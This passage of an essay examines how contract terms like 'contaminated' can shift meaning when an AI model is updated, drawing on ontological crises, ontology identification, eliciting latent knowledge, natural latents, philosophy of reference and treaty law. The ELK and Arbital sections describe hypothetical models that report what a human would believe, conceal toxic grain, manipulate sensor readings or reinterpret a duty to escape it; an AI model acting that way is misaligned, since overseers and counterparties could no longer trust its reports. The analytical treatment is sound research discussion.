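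With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias towards the word "no" and the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when Huang only reversed the question, but the fuller test found a strong bias towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. If an update changed such a bias, the number of "contaminated" verdicts would change even though the model's concept of contamination hadn't. The grain parties can check for this by also asking whether each batch is free of contamination, and by varying the order and labels of the answers.

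The buyer may also use its own model to check the supplier's work, and that model can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly testing the checking model on a small anchor set labelled by people. If the checker's scores on that set stay the same while the supplier's results get worse, the problem is on the supplier's side. The method worked for a silent version change and for a stricter prompt, but it doesn't show whether the checker's concept or its skill has changed.

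The parties can separate those two by giving the model the facts it would otherwise have to infer. Suppose they rerun both versions ten times on each of the 20 grain batches that the supplier's update released. On 4 batches, both versions' answers vary at similar rates, so the original difference was probably random. On the other 16, the old version almost always answers "contaminated" and the new one almost never does. The parties then add the laboratory's toxin readings to the input. The new version now calls 9 of the 16 contaminated, which suggests that it had misread the other evidence. It still releases the remaining 7, all with readings between 8 and 10 units, so its threshold has probably moved.

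For the 4 wavering batches, the supplier could use the majority verdict of several runs, and for the 9 misread ones it could include toxin readings in every future input. Neither remedy would help with the last 7, because the new model has the relevant facts but applies a different rule to them.

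## Translating an old term into a new world model

The disagreement over the last seven grain batches is fairly easy to resolve, because both models can describe the batches by the same toxin readings. Translation is harder when the new model has no category like the old one, for example when it rates batches only by the illness they would cause if used as flour, animal feed or fuel.

In de Blanc's example of such an ontological crisis, an agent that has learned classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum ontology without atoms, it can't tell which states meet its goal.

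A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc objects that a reading is only a proxy for the state of the world, and that the agent might manipulate the reading. A quarantine duty that depends only on the toxin meter at the supplier's gate has the same weakness, because the supplier could satisfy it by adjusting the meter.

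### Composing the old goal with a map

De Blanc's solution is to translate. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a utility function U that gives every state in O₀ a value. For a duty, U can be 1 in the states the duty covers and 0 elsewhere. A translation map φ assigns each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or spreads it over several with probabilities. The agent then values a new state s by translating it and applying the old goal:

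(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U(t)

where t runs over the old states. The map goes from new to old because the agent starts with a situation described in new terms and needs a description that the old goal can evaluate.

To choose φ, de Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. φ should depend only on these matrices, not on the states' names. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one.

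He therefore looks for a pair of maps that let each model simulate the other. The second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be a true inverse. To simulate an action in the new model, he translates the current state into the old ontology, takes the action there and translates the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.

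The measure of error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same, and it grows as Q gives a lower probability to what happens under P. De Blanc's program searches for the maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the divergences for all the columns of a matrix. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, which would make the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

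### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs with random starting points is shown below. Each column shows how one new square translates into old ones.

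| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gives a value of 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the others. When composed with the map, it gives 1 to the fifth new square and 0 to the others, so the goal is still "stand at the right end." *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, points out that discussions of the subject tend to use examples like this one, where it is moderately obvious what people would want.

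The answer is much less obvious in a small, invented extension of the example, where a cleaning firm's agent promises a building owner's agent to keep the second square clear. The same map gives new square 2 a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of 0.503, so the old text does not settle whether the duty covers the middle square. Philosophers call it partial reference when a term divides between two things in this way.

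The 0.503 comes from a search for the least bad fit between the two models, and the fit is poor. It doesn't express doubt about where a box is. Both agents may know that the box is on the middle square, and measuring its position again wouldn't move the number towards 0 or 1. If the cleaning robot moves right from the middle square, it ends up on square 4 in the new model. The simulation through the old model gives only a 36% chance of square 4, with a 50% chance of square 5 and a 14% chance that the robot is back on square 3. De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true of the end squares, but the middle square maps back to itself with a probability of only 28%.

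The criterion doesn't determine a single reading either. Reversing both corridors from left to right gives another pair of maps with exactly the same score, in which the middle square has a weight of 0.496 on "second" and 0.503 on "third". If the parties had agreed that the duty applies to any square with a weight above one half, it would apply to the middle square under one map but not the other. De Blanc's search also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, so two honest parties could run the same program from different starting points and adopt different maps.

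The choice of map matters less when the obligation can vary by degrees. If the owner paid the firm $100 a month for clearing the second square, the translated payment for the middle square would be $50.30 under one map and $49.60 under the other. An agent that maximises expected utility can treat any value this way, but many duties are all or nothing, such as the supplier's duty to quarantine a batch rather than sell it for flour.

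De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so without changes it would not apply to an update that let the grain model read toxin measurements for the first time.

### Keeping the old model for the old term

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects its owner's spare change. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function is defined in terms of coins, while the new model contains only particles. In an agreement, a crash would be one of the better outcomes, because both parties would learn that the term no longer matched anything in the model. A language model will more often keep judging whether the term applies, so the parties may not notice the problem.

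People know about particles too, but they haven't restated their values in terms of them. Wei Dai suggests that they keep their everyday ontology and values, and use physics only where it improves a prediction. The grain supplier could do something similar by using the new model for prices and logistics while still using the old one to decide which batches are contaminated. This needs no map between the ontologies. As one commenter on the post explains, if one process sorts the world into categories and another assigns values to those categories, together they assign a value to the world. Both parties also accepted the old model's classifications when they signed, so neither has to trust a translation that the other proposes.

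However, Wei Dai doubts that the human version would still work in a future with merged minds or vast numbers of copies, because everyday categories developed without such cases. The old grain model would likewise give a verdict on a crop it had never seen, but that verdict would mean little. The arrangement also ends when the provider withdraws the old model.

Wei Dai raises the possibility that human values have no principled translation, because evolution assembled the human world model haphazardly. Another commenter thinks instead that too many translations would satisfy any reasonable list of requirements. The corridor example supports the second view, at least for small models. A single agent can pick any acceptable translation without harming anyone else's interests, but two parties to an agreement will tend to pick different ones. The supplier has a reason to prefer the one that leads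 to the fewest quarantined batches.

### What the new description leaves open

AI alignment researchers call a related problem ontology identification. The problem is how to specify a goal so that an agent can still identify what the goal refers to after the agent's representation of the world changes. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates this with an agent that has unlimited computing power and the goal of making as much diamond as possible. The agent's programmers know only the physics of atoms, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

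If the agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, it will explain evidence of nuclear physics as a simulation running on a giant computer made of such atoms. It will keep its old idea of carbon and try to make diamonds outside the simulation. Arbital compares this to caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Similarly, a supplier's agent could take "contaminated" to mean only the old model's category, conclude that no batch in the new ontology belongs to that category, and decide that it owes nothing under the grain agreement.

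The common-sense alternative is to identify carbon atoms with nuclei that contain six protons and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and presents it as an open problem. Even a successful rebinding raises questions that did not arise under the old definition. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon depends on what the goal was for. In the grain agreement, a batch that is harmful as flour but harmless as fuel raises the same kind of question.

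Arbital suggests that an agent should refer such ambiguities to its programmers, especially if different answers would lead to different plans, and should not optimise for a weighted mix of the possible meanings. De Blanc's composition produces such a mix. Asking is better when a duty has no useful middle value. But the diamond agent's programmers presumably want the same thing, whereas the buyer and the supplier want different answers about fuel-grade grain. Asking only one of them would let that party set the terms of the duty.

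A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand. If an agent learned what a diamond is from its perceptions, the same learning process could find diamonds again under a new theory. The grain parties could do this by training each new model on the anchor set, but the labels can't separate two definitions that give the same verdict on every case in the set. For example, if every batch at signing was for flour, "harmful as flour" and "harmful in its intended use" both fit all the verdicts.

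Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for easier cases. If something people value turns out to consist of something else, the new thing should take its place in their values. People who valued warmth would still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, the duty in the grain agreement would move from "contaminated" to whatever contamination turns out to consist of.

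This is a normative proposal, and Arbital concedes that consistency alone doesn't support it. An agent that stopped valuing warmth altogether would be just as consistent as one that valued particle motion. The argument appeals to people who are still undecided, but a supplier that saves money by discarding the old category may not find it persuasive. Parties that want to rely on the rule therefore need to write it into their agreement.

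The default also fails when the old term combined several things. If "warmth" once covered both chili peppers and fireplaces, someone has to decide whether to keep valuing both. It can also fail when a false theory shaped the definition. If people had valued heat as a fluid called caloric, looking for the closest thing to a fluid might lead them to electricity. It would make more sense to start again from their original liking for warmth. The grain parties could likewise go back to the purpose of their agreement, but they may have had different purposes. The buyer wanted safe flour, and the supplier may have accepted the duty only because it expected to quarantine about 6% of its grain.

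### Checking that the new model reports what it represents

A written translation of the old term doesn't guarantee that the model's answers follow it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Another, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

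The predictor might represent what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's representation and converts its position into the human category. Another, the human simulator, uses only the forecast video and predicts what a person watching it would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data don't distinguish between them. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and both are asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

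An anchor set has the same limitation. In a hypothetical case, a chemical wash removes toxin from the outside of the grain, where the laboratory takes its samples, but leaves it inside. The supplier's new model may represent the remaining toxin and still classify the batch as clean, because it has learned to predict the laboratory's verdict. This could happen even if the model reproduced all 1,000 verdicts from signing.

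The buyer could add batches it has prepared itself, so that it knows what is in them without an inspection. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy, in which the person who plans the deception supplies the correct labels. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts would still pass this test but fail on a trick that no person could understand. They also try penalising the simulator for complexity, which fails if the predictor is so large that translating from it takes more code than imitating a person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, and a counterexample in which the reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video.

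These counterexamples describe the worst case and don't show that current models behave this way. Christiano and colleagues also set borderline cases aside and count only unambiguously wrong answers. A solution would therefore keep a supplier's model from concealing toxic grain, but it would not settle the middle square of the corridor.

### Terms that every adequate model can express

The parties would need to worry less about translation if they could choose terms that any good successor model is bound to be able to express. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is possible. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers and doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

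- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose the grain parties define a "contaminated" delivery as one from a silo infested with mould. Each delivery comes in two trucks, whose test results are X₁ and X₂. If the grain in a silo is well mixed, both trucks carry toxin when the silo is infested and neither does when it is clean. Either result is then enough to tell whether the silo was infested, which gives redundancy. Once that is known, any remaining variation in one result is unrelated to variation in the other, which gives mediation.

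Suppose Bob's model describes deliveries differently but also explains everything the two trucks have in common. If one of his states left open whether the silo was infested, finding toxin in the first truck would still be evidence about the second. The trucks would not be independent given that state, so his latent would not explain everything they have in common. Every state in his model must therefore determine whether the silo was infested, even if he has no word for it.

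Suppose Alice's latent satisfies mediation. The theorem states that she can guarantee it is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so each of them must determine Alice's. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they can't have two competing maps as they did in the corridor.

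Suppose instead that mould grows in pockets, so that a truck from an infested silo carries toxin 30% of the time and one from a clean silo 2% of the time. Infestation still explains why the trucks' results tend to match, but neither result is enough to tell for certain whether the silo is infested. A new model could make the same predictions with no state that corresponds to "infested". Many terms that parties care about are probably like this, because hidden defects usually don't show up in every sample.

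The results also hold approximately, with errors measured in bits of entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with the same coin. The two records usually match, and seeing the flips behind one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines each record to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, much as disputes about a toxin limit would come from batches close to the limit.

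For rare terms, an error of 0.12 bits is large. A yes-or-no term that covers half of all cases carries 1 bit of information, but one that covers six cases in a thousand carries only about 0.05, so a new model could lose the rare term completely and still be within the guaranteed 0.12 bits. The parties would have to set the permitted error separately for each term.

The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two observations, but developers often update a model to improve its predictions. The parties can look for two observations on which the old and new models still agree, such as repeated laboratory tests. *Condensation and relevance* explains that condensation, a related theory Eisenstat published in 2025, also starts from agreement on a few given observations.

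Wentworth and Lorell note that even where a natural latent exists, agents still have to work out which words refer to it. Anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is probably deeply confused, according to a reply about the project's plans in the online discussion of *Natural latents*. For now, the theorem is more useful as a guide to choosing terms than as a test of a particular update.

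### A map that both parties can accept

Most of this work concerns one agent's own goals, or how people can understand an AI system. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes closer to the two-party case. It describes a map that puts one agent's states into a form another agent's model can process, but says that such a map does not guarantee agreement. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that agents with a shared model automatically understand one another, and adds that they can all act in good faith and still end up with an error.

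*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) offers a way to handle cases where no exact translation exists. It studies agents whose languages describe different ranges of possibilities, and uses two operators instead of one for each direction of translation. The two operators give the same result when the agents recognise the same possibilities. The paper's conditions for a good translation are met exactly when there is a joint set of states that each language describes incompletely.

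Parties to an agreement could adapt this by writing a narrow and a wide translation of each term. The narrow one would include only the new states that every acceptable map places under the old term, and the wide one would include any state that at least one acceptable map places there. In the corridor, the narrow translation of "second square" is new square 2, and the wide one adds the middle square. De Blanc's map and its mirror image agree about the other four squares, so the parties could accept that part at once and negotiate only about the middle square.

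The parties would need information that neither model's structure contains. If the owner wanted the second square clear because a door opens onto it, they can settle the question by checking which of the five squares the door opens onto. For the grain, they would have to ask how the buyer meant to use the batches, and whether the supplier knew.

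## Deciding whether the old term still refers to the same thing

Two parties can accept the same translation map and still disagree about the old term's reference, which is what the term picked out in the world. In the invented grain agreement, "contaminated" could have referred to grain carrying a certain toxin or to whatever the old model and its users put in that category. Whether the update changed the supplier's duty or only its skill depends partly on which of these the term referred to. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1960s about whether a word keeps its reference when scientists replace a theory but keep its vocabulary, and their positions suggest different tests for judging an agreement.

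### The case that reference changes with the theory

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which applied to the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and to the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's. Kuhn later explained such cases by a rule that no two kinds in a classification can share members unless one kind includes the other, as animals include dogs. A Ptolemaic astronomer would therefore have had to reorganise his vocabulary, rather than just add to it, to adopt the Copernican sense of "planet".

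Feyerabend held that a theory determines the meaning of the words used to test it. For an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and for a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled it. If one of them asserted the sentence and the other denied it, they would only seem to contradict each other. On this view, if a supplier's agent called a batch clean and a buyer's agent called it contaminated, both could be right, and a judge would first have to decide whose definitions applied.

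Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how people can use a word the same way for years and then diverge. Some students learn "mass" from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and later find the law of gravity by experiment. Others learn it from the law of gravity and find the second law by experiment. Both groups agree about the mass of every object. But if astronomers found that the moon's orbit didn't fit the theory, each group could consider changing only the law it had found by experiment. Two grain models could be in a similar position if one had learned "contaminated" from laboratory readings and the other from reports of illness. They would agree until a batch had a high reading but made nobody ill.

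Kuhn insisted that incommensurable theories can still be compared. He also thought that anyone can learn an older vocabulary, even where no exact translation exists. Passages in Aristotle's physics that had seemed absurd to him made sense once he saw that "motion" covered every change with two end points, not just change of place. A judge can use the same historical method by learning how people used the disputed term and related terms when the agreement was signed, then deciding the case in that vocabulary. This method suits terms that belong to a system of classification, such as the grades in a grain standard, where moving one boundary moves others.

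### Naming a thing before knowing what it is

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to a thing without having a correct description of it. In Kripke's theory, a name starts with an "initial baptism", in which someone attaches it to an object by pointing or by a description. Later speakers refer to the same object through a chain of uses that leads back to the baptism. In Kripke's example, a speaker who can hardly tell the physicist Richard Feynman from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann still refers to Feynman when he uses the name "Feynman", because other people passed the name on to him.

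Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, applied a similar idea to substances. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. Nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart in 1750, and a person on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam held that the word on Earth still referred to H₂O in 1750, just as it did in 1950. Speakers use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as their samples, and finding out what makes two samples the same can take a long scientific investigation.

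Suppose the parties to the grain agreement had signed it before anyone identified fumonisin. They called grain "contaminated" if it was discoloured and smelled of mould, because such grain had made animals ill. Chemists later traced the illness to fumonisin. A judge who follows the causal theory would ask whether a disputed batch contains the same substance as the batches the parties pointed to at signing. By that test, grain that looks clean but contains fumonisin was contaminated all along, although neither party could have known.

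The test only works if most of the samples have something relevant in common. Putnam recognised this and allowed for fallback conditions in case someone teaching the word "water" had pointed to a glass of gin by mistake. If chemists find fumonisin in 55 of the 60 batches from signing, a judge can reasonably treat the other five as errors. If they find fumonisin in 25, a pesticide in 20 and nothing harmful in the remaining 15, the samples don't identify a single substance, so the test gives no answer.

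McDowell (2025) notes that philosophers usually read Kuhn as holding that a word's whole meaning consists of definitions and links to other terms, and that they take causal theories to rule out incommensurability. Kuhn replied that the causal theory works well for "gold", because atomic number 79 picks out nearly the same samples that people have always called gold. It works less well for "water", because H₂O includes ice and steam, while chemists in 1750 regarded liquidity as essential to water. Picking out what they called "water" therefore takes two properties, being H₂O and being liquid, and if two are allowed, someone has to explain why a third or fourth shouldn't be. Kuhn conceded that ordinary speakers, unlike scientists, have used "water" much as they use "gold".

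"Contaminated" has the same difficulty, because it requires a harmful amount of the toxin, and chemistry doesn't determine whether the limit is 8 units or 10. The causal test can identify the toxin, but the limit has to be set some other way.

Critics also complain that causal theories make reference too easy, since almost any observation has some cause that a term could be said to name. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* defends a hybrid theory in which a term refers to whatever fits a causal description. Hao argues that such a description can be exactly true and survive a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. For the grain parties, "the substance in these stored samples that turns this reagent blue at 20 °C" would probably last longer than "the substance that spoils grain".

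### How "Madagascar" moved

Gareth Evans found a case in which reference changed although everyone thought they were following existing usage. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. *Proper name change* (1998) explains that this threatens Kripke's theory because a historical chain connects present speakers to Polo, and Polo's use to the mainland. Under that theory, "Madagascar" should still refer to the mainland. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Evans agreed that an account of names needs a causal component, but he thought the causal theory was inadequate without amendment.

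His amendment was that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it. Most of what Europeans believed about "Madagascar" eventually came from the island, so the name came to refer to it. Something similar could happen in the grain trade if the supplier's new model sorted so many batches that most records about "contaminated" grain came from its classifications. The word in current trade use might then refer to the new category without anyone deciding to change it. The signed agreement would not automatically take on the new meaning, just as a document written before Polo's mistake would still be about the mainland.

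Philosophers disagree about whether the name "Madagascar" changed its referent. Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that a new name was created instead. On that view, the supplier's update would introduce a second term with the same spelling, and the old one would keep its referent. Michaelson, in *The Vagaries of Reference*, defends the causal theory by arguing that uses of a name are events and some features of events become clear only in retrospect. If so, perhaps nobody could have known at the time whether Polo had made a mistake or started a new usage. A judge might face the same uncertainty a week after a model update. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) suggests that the decisive shift came in the 16th century, at least 170 years after Polo's death.

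According to the teaching notes *Kripke's theory of reference*, adjacent uses in a chain must be "properly linked". Good intentions are not enough, because Polo thought he was following local usage. A supplier that sincerely meant to keep the old sense of "contaminated" could make the same mistake, so a judge tracing the chain of uses should ask whether anyone checked the new model against the original samples.

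### When a term partly refers to two things

Hartry Field took an intermediate position in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), based on partial reference, which the middle square of the corridor illustrated. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he argued that in such cases no fact determines which of the two things the term refers to. His example was "mass" as Newtonians used it. In Newton's physics, a body's mass times its velocity gives its momentum, and its mass doesn't depend on its speed. No single quantity in relativity has both properties. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but grows with speed, while rest mass stays constant but gives the wrong momentum for fast bodies. The two are related by

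m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where m is relativistic mass, m₀ is rest mass, v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light.

Suppose a contract written in Newtonian terms limits the "mass" of a body to 1.1 kg, and a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 0.6 of the speed of light. Its relativistic mass is 1 kg / √(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg. The body meets the limit if "mass" means rest mass and breaks it if "mass" means relativistic mass. As in the corridor example, further measurement won't settle the dispute.

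Under Field's rule, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable reading of the term, false if it is false on every reading, and otherwise neither. This limits the range of cases a judge can't settle. At 0.6 of the speed of light, bodies with a rest mass of up to 0.88 kg meet the limit on both readings, and those above 1.1 kg break it on both. The rule leaves only the bodies in between unsettled. At the speed of an airliner, the readings for a 1 kg body differ by less than a billionth of a gram, so the contract could work for centuries before anyone noticed a problem.

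For the unsettled bodies, the judge needs a reason from outside the term. If the limit is meant to protect a wall from impact, momentum matters, which favours relativistic mass. If it restricts how much metal the supplier can use, rest mass makes more sense.

### Reference that depends on the occasion

Philip Kitcher proposed that different uses of the same term can have different referents. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. On Kitcher's account, the phrase refers to nothing when Priestley uses it for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, but it refers to oxygen when he uses it for the gas he collected and breathed. Kitcher calls the set of ways a term's uses can get their referents the term's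 reference potential. Kitcher (1982) applied the account to genes and described scientists as coming to understand better what they have been talking about.

A judge who follows Kitcher reads an agreement clause by clause. Suppose the supplier's old model calculated a "spoilage index", and researchers later show that the index measures no real property of grain. One clause requires the supplier to remove "the contaminated batches now in silo 4", and it still refers to those batches, which both parties had inspected. Another clause sets a discount for grain that is "contaminated, meaning a spoilage index above 50", so the term in that clause depends on the failed theory.

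The main difficulty is telling the two kinds of use apart. Priestley believed that the gas in his vessel was air without phlogiston, so he probably had both descriptions in mind much of the time. Contracts are sometimes easier, because a clause may state whether it relies on a definition or on particular batches.

A clause can also be worth keeping even if its main term refers to nothing. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory was partly right about the causal structure of the world, and that successful reference isn't the key to defending scientific realism. Similarly, even if "spoilage" was never a single property, batches with a high spoilage index may have made animals ill more often, in which case the buyer would still have a reason to want them quarantined.

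### Cases that nobody had in mind

The theories so far assume that something at the time of signing already settled the disputed case. Mark Wilson questioned this in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982). He imagined islanders who have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one in the air, they call it a bird and believe they are using the word as they always have. If they first find it on the ground with people inside, they call it a house. Their earlier use of "bird" doesn't favour either outcome, and whether they extend the word to aeroplanes depends on how they first encounter one.

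Kuhn gives a similar example from zoology, an animal that lays eggs but suckles its young. Zoologists eventually classed it as a mammal, but by then being a mammal was "not what it was before". The historian's test fails here because the old vocabulary did not settle whether such an animal was a mammal.

Wilson's example suggests asking whether the verdict would have changed if the new cases had arrived in another order. A judge can't rerun the history of a human community, but the grain parties can come close if they still have the old model. They could give copies of it the same new crops in different orders, then ask each copy about the disputed batch. If the verdicts depend on the order, the old usage probably didn't settle the case, and neither party can fairly claim that it did. If the verdicts are all the same, that is weaker evidence that the old usage did settle it, since the copies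 share any biases the model had.

### Keeping the same topic

Conceptual engineers are philosophers who deliberately try to improve concepts. A standard objection, going back to P. F. Strawson, is that revising a concept only changes the subject. Herman Cappelen replied that topics are broader than extensions, so people can still talk about the same topic, and even say the same thing, after a word's extension has changed. Sally Haslanger and others instead look for continuity in a concept's function. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) complains that debates about whether conceptual engineering is possible are confusing because the participants start from very different accounts.

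Cappelen's test is too weak for most agreements. Both versions of the supplier's model are plainly about contamination, yet the update exempted a third of the batches that the duty originally covered. A change of topic would be strong evidence that the duty had changed, but staying on topic doesn't show that the duty is the same.

A functional test is stricter, because the judge asks whether the revised term still does what the parties needed it to do. If they used "contaminated" to keep harmful grain out of flour, a model that releases harmful grain fails. But the parties may have wanted different things from the term, and terms with different meanings can have the same function. "Harvested in a wet year" might also keep some bad grain out of flour, but it doesn't mean "contaminated".

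McPherson and Plunkett (2024) doubt that one relation covers every case. They treat "topic continuity" as a device that helps people coordinate on several concerns, and the weight of each concern varies with the context. Their example is John Rawls, whose ideas about justice changed over his life. It would be odd to say that he had stopped discussing justice. However, if a payment had depended on whether a policy was "just", the recipient would have cared a great deal about which of his views applied.

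Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, considers projects that need an especially strong form of continuity. He starts from the view that concepts are ways of thinking, so changing a concept means replacing it, and examines how the subject matter can stay the same anyway. If it can, "contaminated" may still have the same subject even though the supplier replaced its model's whole way of classifying grain.

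### Matching the test to the term

The causal test is most useful for natural kinds such as fumonisin, which have an underlying nature that scientists can investigate. If a new model and an old one disagree about whether a batch contains fumonisin, chemists can compare the batch with a reference sample.

Artefact terms usually fit a functional test better. Putnam, however, extended his theory to "pencil". According to the University of Washington notes, he reasoned that if the things people on Twin Earth write with turned out to be organisms, we would conclude that there were no pencils there. He may be right about organisms, but a "sealed container" made of a plastic invented after signing is still a sealed container if it keeps moisture out. A judge who required the same material as the original samples would defeat the purpose of the clause.

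For an evaluative term such as "sound" when applied to grain, a judge can check whether both parties are still answering the same question about quality. This check doesn't establish how good the grain has to be, so the parties also need an agreed standard or a person they trust to decide.

"Contaminated" combines a substance, an amount and a judgment about harm, so the tests can conflict. The table shows the results of three of these tests on four invented batches, again assuming the parties signed before anyone had identified fumonisin.

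| Batch | Called "contaminated" at signing? | Same substance as the samples? | Harmful in its intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks clean, contains fumonisin, sold for flour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Discoloured but harmless, sold for flour | Yes | No | No |
| Discoloured, contains a different toxin, sold for flour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Looks clean, contains fumonisin, sold for fuel | No | Yes | No |

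The three tests never all agree, so Field's rule would leave every batch unsettled if the judge accepted all three readings. But if the negotiation records show that the parties cared about discolouration only as a sign of danger, the judge can discard the reading based on appearance. The clean-looking batch for flour is then contaminated on both remaining readings, and the harmless batch on neither. The other two batches depend on whether the parties were worried about one particular substance or about any harm to people eating the flour. Concern about the substance is more plausible if the agreement required quarantine even for grain sold as fuel, and concern about harm is more plausible if it exempted fuel.

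## Choosing the date of meaning in treaties

None of those tests settles which year's meaning counts. Suppose the whole grain trade comes to call more kinds of grain "contaminated" than it did when two companies signed their contract. A judge could apply the fixed meaning, which the term had when the parties made the agreement, or the evolving meaning, which it has when someone applies it. International tribunals have faced this choice for about a century, because treaties can last for generations and no legislature can update their wording. Treaty law binds states and doesn't govern a contract between grain companies, but the companies have a similar problem, since each interprets the agreement for itself and has a stake in the result.

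### Huber's two-part rule

In 1925, the Netherlands and the United States agreed to arbitrate their competing claims to Palmas, a small island south of the Philippines. The United States got its claim from Spain, which had ceded the Philippines in 1898 and traced its own claim to discovery in the 16th century. The Swiss judge Max Huber decided the case alone. His ruling, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award of the Tribunal* (1928), contains a two-part rule that lawyers call intertemporal law.

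First, the law in force at the time of an act determines whether the act creates a right, so 16th-century law determines what Spain gained by discovering the island. Second, whether the right still exists depends on how the law has developed since. Later law required a state to keep exercising authority over territory it claimed. The Dutch had done so peacefully and continuously, and Huber held that this outweighed whatever incomplete title Spain had gained by discovery.

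Huber's rule concerns rights to territory, but lawyers sometimes confuse it with a rule about the meaning of words. In the grain agreement, the first part of the rule would help decide whether the parties had made a binding contract, and the second whether a later food-safety law could alter or end the duty. Neither part would settle which batches "contaminated" covers. But his distinction between creating a right and continuing to hold it gave later tribunals two dates to choose from.

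### Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention

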